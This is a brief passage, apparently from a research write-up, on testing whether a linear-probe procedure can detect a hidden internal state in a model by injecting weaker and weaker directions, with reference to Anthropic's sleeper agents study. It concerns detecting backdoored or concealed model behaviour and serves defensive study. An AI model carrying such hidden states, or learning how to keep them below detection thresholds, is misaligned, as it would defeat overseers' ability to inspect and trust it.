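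The strength of the added direction matters, because a state as prominent as the one in Anthropic's sleeper agents would be easy to find. The team should weaken the direction until the procedure fails to find it. Suppose the procedure still finds a direction that shifts activations by 10% of their typical length, but misses one that shifts them by 5%. The null result is then evidence against a refusal state that consistently shifts model 4's activations by 10% or more, but the model could still have a weaker state or one that a linear probe can't detect.
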